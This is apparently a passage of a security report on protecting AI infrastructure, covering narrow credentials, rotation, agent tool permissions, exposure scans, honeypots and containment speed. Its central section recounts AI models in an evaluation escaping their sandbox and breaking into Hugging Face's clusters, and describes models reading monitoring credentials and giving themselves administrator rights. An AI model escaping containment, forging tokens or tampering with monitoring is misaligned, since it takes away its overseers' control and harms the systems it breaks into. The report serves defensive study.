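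| What the intruder tries | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Read new uploads | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the company's other stored files | Allowed | Refused |
| Call models | Any model, including the most expensive | Only the embedding model |
| Read secrets in the secret store | All of them | Only the worker's database login |
| Change other programs | Allowed, which gives the intruder those programs' rights too | Refused |
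| Create a new user with a permanent key | Allowed, so access outlasts the token | Refused |

Both tokens expire after an hour, but this hardly limits an intruder with the broad role, who can create a permanent user in the first minute. An intruder with the narrow role can take recent uploads, use the embedding model and, if the network allows it, connect to the vector database. This is still a serious breach if the uploads are confidential, but it doesn't give the intruder access to the rest of the cloud account.

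AWS traces one attack through its logs. An intruder using a role called "webdev" tried to create a user, which AWS refused because the role didn't permit it. About an hour and a half later, the intruder used the same role to call one of Amazon's models, and the call succeeded. Unless the web developers needed that model, the role was too broad, and removing one permission would have prevented the misuse.

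Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes an intruder who had enough rights to create users and give them permission to call models, but who failed in every attempt to use one. The victim's service control policy, which limits what identities in an AWS account can do whatever their own permissions allow, blocked the attempts. The intruder created two more users and failed with those too. This is one of the few published cases in which a setting visibly worked. The policy suited a company that didn't need the blocked models, but a company that uses Bedrock would have to allow some models and block the rest.

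Such limits can also stop a credential meant for one service from being used on others. When someone creates a long-lived key for Bedrock alone, AWS creates a user that the key belongs to. Elastic's *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* warns that an intruder may add ordinary access keys or a console password to this user and then use it outside Bedrock. Elastic recommends an account-wide policy that forbids both additions, since no normal procedure requires them.

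### Team keys, spending limits and database accounts

Microsoft advises operators to issue each team a separate gateway key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the master key. If ten teams each have a limit of $200 a day, someone who steals one team's key can spend no more than that. The operator can also cancel the stolen key without interrupting the other nine teams. Cancelling a shared key would stop everyone's work, so people may hesitate to do it while the charges grow.

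Limits at the gateway don't help if an intruder steals the key issued by the provider, because the intruder can send requests to the provider directly. The operator needs a second limit on the provider's side. According to Sugue, Google recommends spending caps, quotas for each model and restrictions on which models a key can use.

The limit also has to cover the whole cloud project, not just each service account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around limits on how fast each could send requests. A project-wide cap would have caught the combined use, and a role without permission to create accounts would have prevented the tactic altogether. However, an intruder can use up the budget under a hard cap and leave the company's own chatbot out of service. Many operators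 will accept that to avoid a million-dollar bill, but a hospital might prefer an alarm and a quick human decision.

Microsoft recommends restricting the gateway's database account to the objects the gateway needs. An intruder with that login then can't read other applications' tables or create new database users. They can still read the gateway's own tables, as the LiteLLM intruder did, so it matters what those tables contain.

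The gateway only has to recognise the keys it issues to teams, so it can store a hash of each one, as websites do with passwords. A hash is a scrambled form that can't practically be turned back into the key. Provider keys can't be stored only as hashes, because the gateway has to send the real key with every request. They belong in the secret store, so that someone who copies the database doesn't get them.

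### Changing credentials after a break-in

Rotating a credential means replacing it and cancelling the old one. This has to happen quickly because stolen AI keys reach resale services within minutes, according to a Unit 42 finding cited in Smith's *AI Token Jacking*.

An operator who discovers that keys have been stolen should cancel them at once, rebuild the application from a clean image, and only then enter new ones. In the RAGFlow case, entering new provider keys before rebuilding would have given those to the intruder too. Restarting the existing container might not be enough, because Microsoft found that the hidden program could survive restarts.

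After an intrusion, the operator usually has to replace more credentials than those known to be stolen. For the LiteLLM gateway, these would include the provider keys, the master key, every team's key and the database password. eSecurity Planet recommends reviewing every credential and service that a compromised gateway could reach, not just the gateway's own machine. The operator also has to look for access that the intruder added, such as new users or login keys, because replacing the old credentials doesn't remove it.

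Temporary credentials are difficult to cancel one at a time. An operator who can't wait for them to expire can remove permissions from the role, but this also cuts off the legitimate program until the operator gives it a new role.

Operators sometimes need to rotate credentials even when they haven't seen an intruder. Criminals published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package that, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, sent cloud credentials, build-system secrets and other keys to servers the criminals controlled. Upgrading to a clean version removes the malicious code but doesn't invalidate the stolen keys. Anyone who ran either version should assume that the secrets it could access were stolen.

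### Permissions of AI agents' tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects which tools to use, such as file search or email. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing any credential by hiding instructions in a web page or document the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. If the model follows the instructions, the agent uses its own legitimate permissions on the attacker's behalf.

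*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 incidents and studies of such attacks and found lateral movement in none of the three from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. In one, a calendar invitation hijacked Google Assistant and gave the attacker control of devices in the home. In another, text in a report on the code-sharing site GitHub led an AI browser to take data from the user's Gmail account. The agent already had access to both services, so the attacker didn't need to break into either.

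Many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples. The rising count is good evidence that hijacked agents can spread an attack, but it is little help in estimating how often criminals do this.

The remedy is much the same as for a stolen token. Suppose the company turns its chatbot into an agent that can also look up an employee's remaining leave and email a summary. If the agent has one account that can read the whole personnel database and another that can email anyone, a hidden instruction in an uploaded document could make it send everyone's salary to an outsider. In a narrower design, the lookup tool returns only the logged-in employee's leave balance, and the email tool can write only to that employee.

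The tool or the database has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never reveal other people's data", depends on the same model that the attacker has misled.

An agent's permissions can also change during a task. Brodt and colleagues discuss systems that give an agent only the tools it needs for its current step. For example, the chatbot wouldn't have the email tool while it summarises an uploaded document. They judge that this limits how far an attack spreads but doesn't prevent the hijacking itself. It also takes considerable engineering work and makes the agent less flexible. Asking the user to approve important actions is easier to add, but people sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

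Tool servers also need their own checks on who is calling. eSecurity Planet describes a flaw in older versions of LiteLLM that let outsiders use the tools connected to a gateway without a valid key. If those tools run under a single powerful account, an outsider gains all of that account's permissions, even if no agent is involved. Giving each tool its own account with narrow permissions would limit the damage from a hijacked agent or a flaw in the gateway.

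## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Most of the criminals in those cases stopped once they had a machine to mine cryptocurrency on or a key to sell. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 started on one data-processing worker and went on to reach several clusters, the company's private network and its source code. The case is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face and the intruder's owner have published long accounts.

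The intruders were OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software, in an environment without direct internet access, and the models got out through a package service that many test environments shared. They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their base. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), this base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so the models had to enter through something the public could use.

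Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the models spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside its systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily counts, including 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds.

### From an uploaded file to a worker

Hugging Face's processing workers run in pods on a production cluster and open datasets that anyone can upload. A dataset can include a configuration file that specifies where the worker should find the data. The models first tried configurations that pointed to the metadata service. An allowlist in the data-loading software blocked all of these requests, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-control software. But the allowlist covered only web addresses, so when the models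 pointed a worker at its own local files, the worker opened them.

Early on 11 July a worker returned its environment variables this way, including cloud keys and a permanent database password. The models had not yet run any code at Hugging Face. About eleven and a half hours later, they used a second flaw in the same data-loading software to run commands on a worker. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that its models eventually ran code on 41 workers.

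### From the worker to its node

The allowlist restricted only the data-loading software, so it did not constrain the models once they could run their own code. The models contacted the metadata service directly and received the node's credentials. Wiz had obtained node credentials from the same service in its 2024 test of Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had said it resolved the issues Wiz raised. The fix either never covered the dataset workers or was no longer in place.

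The node's identity had fairly narrow permissions. One model used it to read information about its own node and pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. Other models gained more access with the identity of the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods. The driver's role could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule rejected privileged pods or pods that mounted the host's files. The models created such a pod and gained root on the node. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, they were on eleven nodes, while OpenAI confirms at least one.

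### From one cluster to the company network

That evening, the models read a single object in the cluster's secrets that held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that everything that happened afterwards "descends from it".

One of the keys belonged to an access broker, a service that connects users and programs to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker a single credential with full administrator rights on all the clusters. The models used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the models went from the first worker to administrator and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

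Another key let machines join the company's virtual private network (VPN), which links its internal systems. The models used it to enrol devices 181 times. The network rules around Hugging Face's source code did not block devices on the VPN, and the models had also found a key to the code repositories. The network and identity checks were separate, but Hugging Face kept the keys to both among its clusters' secrets, so an intruder who could read those secrets could pass both. Early on 13 July, the models downloaded four private repositories.

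They also modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Hugging Face's reviewers found that nothing had reached its released software, and its published packages and container images matched the expected versions. The last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

### What the models read and changed

Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions for cybersecurity tests. It found no access to other customer content. The models also read records of searches on the dataset server and logged in to one internal database. Hugging Face found no changes to that database, no sign of bulk copying from it, and no tampering with public models, datasets or apps.

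The known damage grew somewhat as the investigation continued. The stolen secrets included a signing key that let the models issue themselves valid identity tokens. Delinea, working from the July timeline, reported that these forged tokens had been used to read only the intruder's own datasets. OpenAI's later report describes one being used to download a 731-megabyte private file of test material from a user's account.

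By the end of the intrusion, the models held credentials for production databases, several cloud environments, the code repositories and the staff messaging system, as well as dozens of keys for outside services. An intruder who wanted customers' data could have tried all of them, so the amount of data taken is a poor measure of the blast radius.

Cloud permissions were one of the barriers that held. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that they blocked every real change the models attempted. But the models made their destructive requests only as trial runs, which check whether an action is allowed without carrying it out, so the intrusion tested the permissions less severely than a determined saboteur would have.

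### A control for each failure

All the failures at Hugging Face have known remedies, though each remedy leaves something within an intruder's reach.

| What gave way | Control that addresses it | What an intruder could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| An uploaded configuration could read a worker's files and run code | Process each upload in a sandbox that holds no credentials | The upload itself, and any service the sandbox must contact |
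| The worker's environment held permanent passwords and cloud keys | Temporary credentials for a narrow workload identity | Whatever that identity may read |
| Pods could contact the metadata service | A network rule that blocks it for all pods | Anything the pod's own token allows |
| The storage driver could create pods anywhere | A role limited to the driver's task | Pods and disks the driver has to manage |
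| The cluster accepted privileged pods | Admission control | Secrets that an unprivileged pod may read |
| One object held 136 keys | Separate secrets, each readable by one program | The compromised program's own keys |
| One administrator credential worked on every cluster | A separate, limited credential for each cluster | Part of one cluster |
| A reusable VPN key admitted new devices | Single-use keys that open only a few systems | Those few systems |
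| The models could copy the signing key | A service or device that signs tokens without releasing the key | Tokens the intruder can request while still inside |

Default-deny egress would have helped less than usual. It could have blocked the ordinary public websites through which the models sent commands and collected results, but the models also used datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, which a worker that processes datasets has to contact. An operator would have to limit which datasets a worker can read or write during each job to close the dataset channel.

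### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI's own barriers had failed earlier, at Artifactory, the package service that many of its sandboxes accessed with the same login. On 9 July, a model that had gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The model then got out through Artifactory, because the controls had to allow connections to it.

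OpenAI had repaired this service only days before. Models had gained administrator rights on it in late June, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July after it stopped working. Engineers brought up a rebuilt copy, blocked the known flaws and removed the shared login from new workloads. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt copy. Even after the repairs, the sandboxes still depended on one complicated program to keep them off the internet.

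The service could also have given the models a route to other workloads. The models replaced a trusted container image in the service's store with one of their own, so any workload that fetched the image would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did.

On 19 July, in activity unrelated to Hugging Face, models used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's secrets. Some were credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors, so an intruder might have been able to interfere with detection. A little over an hour later, models escaped from an Artifactory container to its node through a publicly known kernel flaw. They also became cluster administrators. As in the earlier calculation with a stolen administrator account, extra layers add little protection if they all depend on the same thing.

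### Repairs at both companies

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also tightened admission control and now blocks all pods from reaching the metadata service. The new admission rules should stop an intruder from moving from pod to node the same way. They are little help against someone who already has a cluster administrator's credential, because an administrator can usually change the rules.

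Hatagale reports that Hugging Face's security software detected the attack during the weekend but rated the alert too low to page anyone. The company says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all workloads in the affected research environment. It cut off their outgoing connections at first, and later removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. In August, OpenAI described broader changes:

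- Stronger sandboxes now hold any workload that runs untrusted code, as well as software that a model's output could compromise.
- The networks are designed so that an intruder who takes over one workload or supporting service can't reach the internet or other internal networks through that alone.
- The company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time, whether or not it is using them.

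The technical report adds that the sandbox and the cluster now restrict network access separately, and that a compromised service should not be able to change its own limits. That would address another part of the 19 July activity, in which models used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed internal systems.

These measures delayed research. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools that could access the internet, then decided individually which workloads could resume. It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads did not yet meet the new requirements.

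It is unclear how much of this resulted from containment. Fortune (2026) reports that the two-week pause had a second cause, OpenAI's finding that an unreleased model called Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also used the time to expand its monitoring, and it has not published a figure for the lost work. Some of the delay probably came from adding boundaries to a system already in heavy use, so an operator who includes the same boundaries from the start would probably lose less time.

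### Ordinary weaknesses at machine speed

Many security specialists regard the intrusion as a familiar failure to separate systems and limit permissions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones: isolating whatever runs code, applying least privilege and using short-lived credentials. Delinea points out that a human intruder could also have exploited the decisive gaps. The record largely supports this view. The models used several previously unknown flaws to get into position, but the broker's credential, the storage driver's role and the missing admission rule were all configuration mistakes.

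Hugging Face agrees that the weaknesses were familiar but thinks the attacker's speed changed their consequences. In its conclusions, reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it notes that most of the actions failed. The models quickly replaced failed approaches, returned to old leads and eventually tried enough options to find an attack chain that worked. Defenders then had to find that chain among thousands of failed actions.

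Suppose each route an intruder tries has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working. An intruder with time for ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, while one who can make a thousand has about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, but operators who tolerate a few obscure weaknesses because they assume nobody has the patience to combine them are taking a larger risk than before.

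The address allowlist refused every web request to the metadata service, so repeating them would have achieved nothing. The models succeeded by finding a route that the allowlist didn't cover. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. One successful intrusion can't prove that, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding which connections and permissions to remove. It favors removing a permission over relying on an intruder not to notice it.

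The two views therefore lead to much the same repairs but differ on urgency. OpenAI's technical report agrees with Hugging Face on speed, but says that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever".

### How far one case can be trusted

The evidence is better than for most break-ins because it comes from both the attacking models and the platform they attacked. Hugging Face recovered the models' logs from their external base and matched them to its platform's records. OpenAI separately found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face also admitted several mistakes, and its account of them is more believable because they are embarrassing.

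Redwood Research, which took no payment from OpenAI, independently investigated the models' behaviour mostly between 7 and 13 July, but did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The description of Hugging Face's internal network still comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The intrusion shows that an intruder can use a chain of ordinary misconfigurations to get from an uploaded file to several production clusters in less than a day. A single case can't show how often that happens. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents during security tests, so escapes from test environments are not unique to OpenAI. But an operator running an ordinary chatbot may never face such a persistent intruder.

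The case also doesn't establish which single repair would have stopped the models. Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most valuable change, because the node's credentials led to wider access in the cluster. However, OpenAI's report says that a model used a compromised worker's service-account token to read the broker's credential. If that token already had permission to read the credential, the models could have reached the other clusters without contacting the metadata service. Hugging Face would then have needed to close both routes, as in the attack-graph example, where neither fix alone brought any improvement.

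## Measurements of exposure, excess permissions and speed of attack

Internet scans and surveys of cloud accounts give a rough idea of how many operators have left openings like those used in past intrusions. Decoy servers show what intruders try once they find an opening.

### AI services open to the internet

In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) used FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines connected to the internet, to look for 15 widely used programs for running language models. They recognised each program by features such as its usual port or the title of its web page. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. When they checked samples by hand, they found that an average of 2.8% had been misidentified.

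A reachable service may still require a login, so the researchers also sent requests without logging in. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of the services, almost half.

| Request sent to Ollama servers without a login | Servers that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report the software version | 22,503 | 14.48% |
| List the models now running | 22,375 | 14.40% |
| List the installed models | 7,001 | 4.50% |
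| Delete a model | 306 | 0.20% |
| Answer a chat message | 300 | 0.19% |

At least 300 servers would apparently let a stranger use a model. The real number is probably higher, because a chat request fails if it names a model the server doesn't have. But about 85% of the Ollama servers answered none of the requests. Of the servers running Open WebUI and Gradio, two programs that provide web pages for using models, fewer than 0.1% answered.

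Counts of exposed services also depend on the method, and they do not show how many organisations are at risk. One domain name accounted for 6,206 of the services, on only two internet addresses, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign of automated hosting from a template. Cisco, using a different search engine, Shodan, found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which hosted models that outsiders could use.

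Much of this exposure comes from defaults, such as Ollama's, that are safe only on a trusted network. Hou and colleagues describe Ollama's interface as public by default, which conflicts with the account in *InferD*, but either way it requires no login. A developer might move Ollama from a laptop to a cloud machine so that the whole team can use it. If that machine has a public address and its firewall allows the port, anyone on the internet can connect, even though the developer followed the instructions.

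Some exposed services have certificates issued to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. Hou and colleagues think the services' operators probably expected only local connections.

The tool servers that AI agents use have the same problem. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, developers generally intend MCP servers for local use or a trusted network, and the MCP specification doesn't require authentication. TrendAI warns that an intruder who finds cloud credentials stored on an MCP server can directly access the company's cloud storage, machines and network settings.

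Attackers look for openings like these. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025 they increasingly got in through customer-managed software, exploiting unpatched applications and permissive firewall rules. Google has an interest in emphasizing its customers' mistakes over its own, but the finding is consistent with the scan results.

A scan occasionally hints at what an intruder could reach next. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) published a security vendor's scan of a million exposed AI services. One chatbot greeted strangers as an assistant "integrated with our cloud management systems" and offered to help deploy infrastructure. If the greeting was accurate, a stranger might have been able to change the company's cloud set-up by asking the chatbot. For most servers, though, an outside scan can't show which identity or secrets the server holds,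 so it measures the chance of a first break-in much better than the blast radius.

### Permissions inside cloud accounts

Surveys of cloud accounts can measure the blast radius more directly because the company running the survey can read each server's permissions, though not all published figures include this measurement. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* cites a company survey in which 90% of cloud environments ran self-hosted AI software, 81% used managed AI services and 63% ran self-hosted models. These shares show how common potential footholds are, but they don't distinguish a model server that can read one folder from one with administrator rights.

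A better guide to onward movement is the finding, cited by Sharma and Sedai, that about half of workload identities were inactive.

An intrusion that Sysdig observed in May 2026 shows why permissions matter more than exposure. The intruder got in through a marimo notebook, a web page where data scientists write and run code. They found two cloud credentials on the machine running it and used them to fetch a login key from AWS's secret store. With that key they logged in to a bastion, a machine that administrators use to enter a private network, and copied a whole internal database. A survey of permissions could have found that the credentials gave access to the secret store, while an internet scan would have counted only one exposed notebook.

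An intruder with administrator rights on the notebook's own machine could also switch off local protections and read other users' files. Operators may be reluctant to remove these rights because they are convenient for data scientists, who often need to install software.

Percentages in such surveys can differ widely depending on whether they count organisations or workloads. Suppose each organisation has 100 notebooks, and 2% of all notebooks have administrator rights they don't need. If the mistakes are independent, about 87% of organisations will have at least one such notebook. The percentage of organisations is more relevant when an intruder can search the whole company for a weak notebook, and the percentage of notebooks is more relevant when the intruder has landed on one by chance.

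Security companies usually survey their own customers, who may have fixed more problems than most companies, or may have bought a scanner because they had more problems to begin with. The surveys also advertise the product that detects the problem. An operator can get a more relevant number by counting the AI workloads in its own account whose identities can read other programs' secrets, change other programs or create users.

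### What decoy servers record

A honeypot is a decoy server that has no real users, so almost anyone who contacts it is scanning or attacking. *InferD* used a honeypot that imitated 14 AI services on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026, and did not run anything visitors sent. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most visitors seem to have been checking what the server offered, since 71% of the addresses sent a single request and 64% of all requests were only for a list of models or the front page.

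In 601 requests, three IP addresses sent the imitation LiteLLM gateway a credential-collecting program to run. The program would have searched the environment variables of every process on the machine and any mounted secrets, then requested temporary credentials from the metadata service and used them to search secret stores. A version that arrived three days later could also query the Kubernetes control plane. The program's makers had prepared to move further into several kinds of cloud without knowing which kind they would reach.

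The program would have hidden the stolen credentials in the gateway's normal reply. Default-deny egress would not have blocked this, because it stops new outgoing connections but has to allow replies on incoming ones. It would still have kept the program from reaching the metadata service and outside secret stores. To protect the credentials already on the machine, the operator would have to keep strangers from connecting to the gateway or inspect its replies.

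Because InferD ran nothing, it couldn't show how far the program would have got. It also held fake credentials for visitors to steal, but nobody used them. The paper describes this as a limitation of a short test on one server, and notes that a skilled attacker could recognise the decoy by asking a question only a real model could answer.

Over 90 days, Wiz observed attacks on decoy deployments of LiteLLM, LangChain, Langflow and other AI software. The decoys let intruders run programs, so Wiz could record what they did after gaining access. One intruder misused LiteLLM's connection test to start a cryptocurrency miner, sent back a valid reply so that the test appeared to succeed, and deleted the miner's files while it kept running. Another hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder. Both intruders adapted ordinary criminal methods to AI servers. Wiz gives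 no totals, so its account doesn't show how common each method is.

According to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, about 1,000 sources reached a decoy MCP server that was also open from May to July 2026. Of these, 596 used the MCP protocol and 24 went on to exploit the server. Nineteen of the 24 looked for credentials, and four tried to escape from the container. Three stolen credentials were later used against a live AWS account. The numbers are small, but they suggest that protecting credentials deserves priority over preventing container escapes.

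Attackers' interest in these servers may be recent. GreyNoise had earlier set up MCP decoys, some with no login, some requiring a key and some with a deliberately exposed key. None attracted an attack specific to MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). The decoys differed in design, which may explain some of the contrast with 2026.

Planted credentials let researchers follow an intruder beyond the first machine. rud.is (2026) describes a thief who posed as the web crawler of the AI company xAI and searched for the files where AI tools and AWS keep credentials. The planted AWS credentials were set to trigger an alert when used. On 29 August, the Tokyo machine used in the theft made 19 requests to models on Amazon Bedrock.

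Decoys provide little evidence about which barriers work. They usually have no real company network behind them, so an intruder who gives up may have met a barrier or found nothing worth taking. Decoys on the internet also miss intruders who are already inside a company.

### How fast intruders move

Published attack times are easy to confuse because they are measured between different events. Some come from decoys, including Sysdig's and the network described in Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*. Others come from break-ins reported by SC Media, Unit 42 and Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, which summarises an investigation by the security company Sygnia.

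| From | To | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of a flaw | First attempt on a decoy | 12 hours 31 minutes | LMDeploy, April 2026 |
| Public disclosure of a flaw | Exploitation on a decoy | Within five days | LiteLLM, reported by Zenity |
| Start of the logins to a bastion | Whole internal database copied | Under two minutes | Notebook intrusion seen by Sysdig, May 2026 |
| First access with a leaked key | Administrator rights | Eight minutes | AWS account, November 2025 |
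| Start of an intrusion | Root credentials and keys to cloud AI systems | Under ten hours | Unit 42's case |
| Start of an intrusion | Extortion attempt | 72 hours | Sygnia's case |

The time from disclosure to the first attempt is mainly a deadline for patching. The flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving models, let outsiders make the server fetch any URL they chose. In an eight-minute session, the first attacker scanned the internal network and, according to SC Media's *LMDeploy vulnerability exploited, highlighting AI infrastructure risks*, tried to access the AWS metadata service.

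An operator who patches once a week would probably have been too late. A rule blocking the metadata service would have protected the node's credentials even before anyone knew about the flaw. Requiring session tokens would probably have helped too, because getting one takes a separate, specially formed request, and a flaw that only lets an attacker fetch addresses usually doesn't allow that.

Attackers begin trying to exploit an AI service open to the internet within hours of its appearing in scan results, Techzine reports. This applies even to fully patched software if the operator doesn't require a login.

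ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) explains that Sygnia's 72-hour figure covers both the break-in and its expansion, and the first onward step may have taken only minutes. The eight minutes and the 72 hours therefore don't show that one intruder was hundreds of times faster than the other. The intruder in the 72-hour case used AI to find secrets, create ways to return, copy databases and disrupt services, all at the same time. A response that stopped only one of these tasks would have left the other three running.

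Security companies also tend to publish their most striking cases, and the first attack on any decoy in a fleet comes sooner than the first attack on a typical server, so the median intrusion may be much slower. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions in which attackers used AI agent frameworks to automate much of the work.

### The deadline for containment

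An alert prevents an intruder's next step only if a person or an automated system acts on it before that step succeeds. Suppose an intruder breaks into the inference server behind a company's chatbot, and the server's identity has far too many permissions. The times below are invented but close to those in the fast cases.

| Minutes after entry | Intruder's step | If software isolates the pod after 30 seconds | If an engineer isolates the pod after 15 minutes |
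|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts a shell on the server | Succeeds and triggers an alert | Succeeds and triggers an alert |
| 1.5 | Sends the server's credentials to an outside machine | Fails | Succeeds |
| 8 | Uses the credentials to become cloud administrator | Can't begin | Succeeds |
| 20 | Copies the document store from the outside machine | Can't begin | Succeeds, because the intruder no longer needs the pod |

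To stop an intruder's next step, defenders have to detect the intruder and respond in less time than that step takes. An engineer who responds after the intruder has gained cloud administrator access can still help, but isolating one pod does very little by then.

Hardening slows the intruder's next step. If the server's identity could read only one folder of model files, the intruder would need another route after sending out the credentials. Finding one might take hours, so an engineer who responds in 15 minutes would be fast enough to stop the attack. At Hugging Face, the models took most of a day to gain wide control, so a person could have intervened if the alert had paged someone.

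### Useful signals

An inference server answers requests and rarely needs to start a shell, a program for entering commands. Wiz recommends watching for AI servers that do, because an unexpected shell is a sign of intrusion whichever flaw the intruder used to get in. This sign is much weaker on notebooks, workflow servers and agent sandboxes, which normally run commands. Some intruders also avoid shells. The credential collector sent to InferD was designed to start as a Python program, so monitoring should cover any unexpected program.

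Unusual secret reads are another good sign of an intruder. A gateway normally reads the same few secrets, often when it starts, so a sudden search through a hundred others deserves an immediate response. Intruders on the decoy MCP server made 248 such lookups. Operators can also plant a fake credential among the real ones. Legitimate programs have no reason to use it, so any use is strong evidence of an intruder.

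A workload identity may also appear somewhere new, such as at an unfamiliar address or in a service it has never used. In the notebook intrusion, Sysdig saw the intruder send 12 cloud requests from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. A rule that counts requests per address would have counted only one or two from each, which is hardly suspicious. Grouping the requests by credential would have shown that one identity was using all 11 addresses.

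Connections to unexpected destinations can reveal cryptocurrency miners, data theft or a hijacked agent. Attackers on Wiz's decoys tried to make agents look up a domain name they controlled, which would confirm that an agent would run their commands. A vector database normally opens no outgoing connections, so a single attempt is worth investigating. The signal is nearly useless for an agent that browses the web, because it contacts new sites all day.

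### Automatic containment and false alarms

Google Cloud recommends more automatic defences in response to faster attacks. One option is to block a suspicious pod's connections with a network rule but leave the pod running. Deleting it destroys the evidence in its memory, and Kubernetes will often start a replacement with the same flaw.

Isolating a pod doesn't revoke credentials already stolen from it. An intruder can also use a stolen AWS key to open a temporary session that outlasts the key. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises advice to deny the user behind such a session all access until the session's credentials expire. It also advises checking every related identity and session, since the intruder may control more than the one that triggered the alert.

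False alarms limit how much an operator can automate. If a rule wrongly flags each pod once a year on average, an operator with 400 pods gets slightly more than one false alarm a day, while real break-ins may be years apart. If the operator acts only when two such rules flag the same pod on the same day, false alarms fall to about one a year, provided that the rules fail independently. They may not, because a software update could easily make a pod start a new program and contact a new address at once.

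The harm done by a mistaken response depends on what it shuts down. If the chatbot has four identical inference pods, software can isolate one while the other three keep answering. Cancelling the gateway's identity would stop the service for everyone. It seems reasonable to isolate single pods automatically on fairly weak evidence, and to cancel shared identities automatically only when the evidence is very strong, such as someone using a planted credential. Otherwise an engineer should decide. An attacker who learned what triggers the stronger response could also set it off to take the service down.

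Infosecurity Magazine lists Sygnia's broader containment measures, which include disabling VPN access until containment is complete, allowing cloud administration only from trusted locations and limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations. Disabling the VPN would also lock out legitimate remote staff, so it suits a confirmed intrusion better than a single alert. The other two measures can be in place all the time, which leaves responders less to do in an emergency.

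The software that carries out these responses needs broad permissions in the cluster and the cloud account, so an intruder who took it over could do serious damage. Its identity should be able to restrict access but not grant it. The intruder could then still interrupt services, but couldn't use that identity to open new routes.

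## Controlled experiments on whether barriers slow attackers, and what they cost

Cyber ranges can show whether a barrier would have stopped an intruder, which decoys on the internet can't. A cyber range is a network that researchers build for attack exercises, usually out of virtual machines, with its own accounts, servers and firewalls. After each attack, they can restore every machine and repeat the attack with only one defence changed. A consistent difference in how far the attacker gets is then probably due to that defence.

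Most published range experiments keep the network fixed and vary the attacker, because they are designed to measure how capable AI models have become. Their results help an operator judge how strong an attacker to prepare for, but not which barrier to build. Few experiments vary the defence, and most of those are small.

### What AI attackers can do in a range

Two of the ranges below belong to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The third, MHBench, is a collection of networks that Singer, Lucas and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University and described in *Incalmo* (2025).

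| Range | Size | Defences during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
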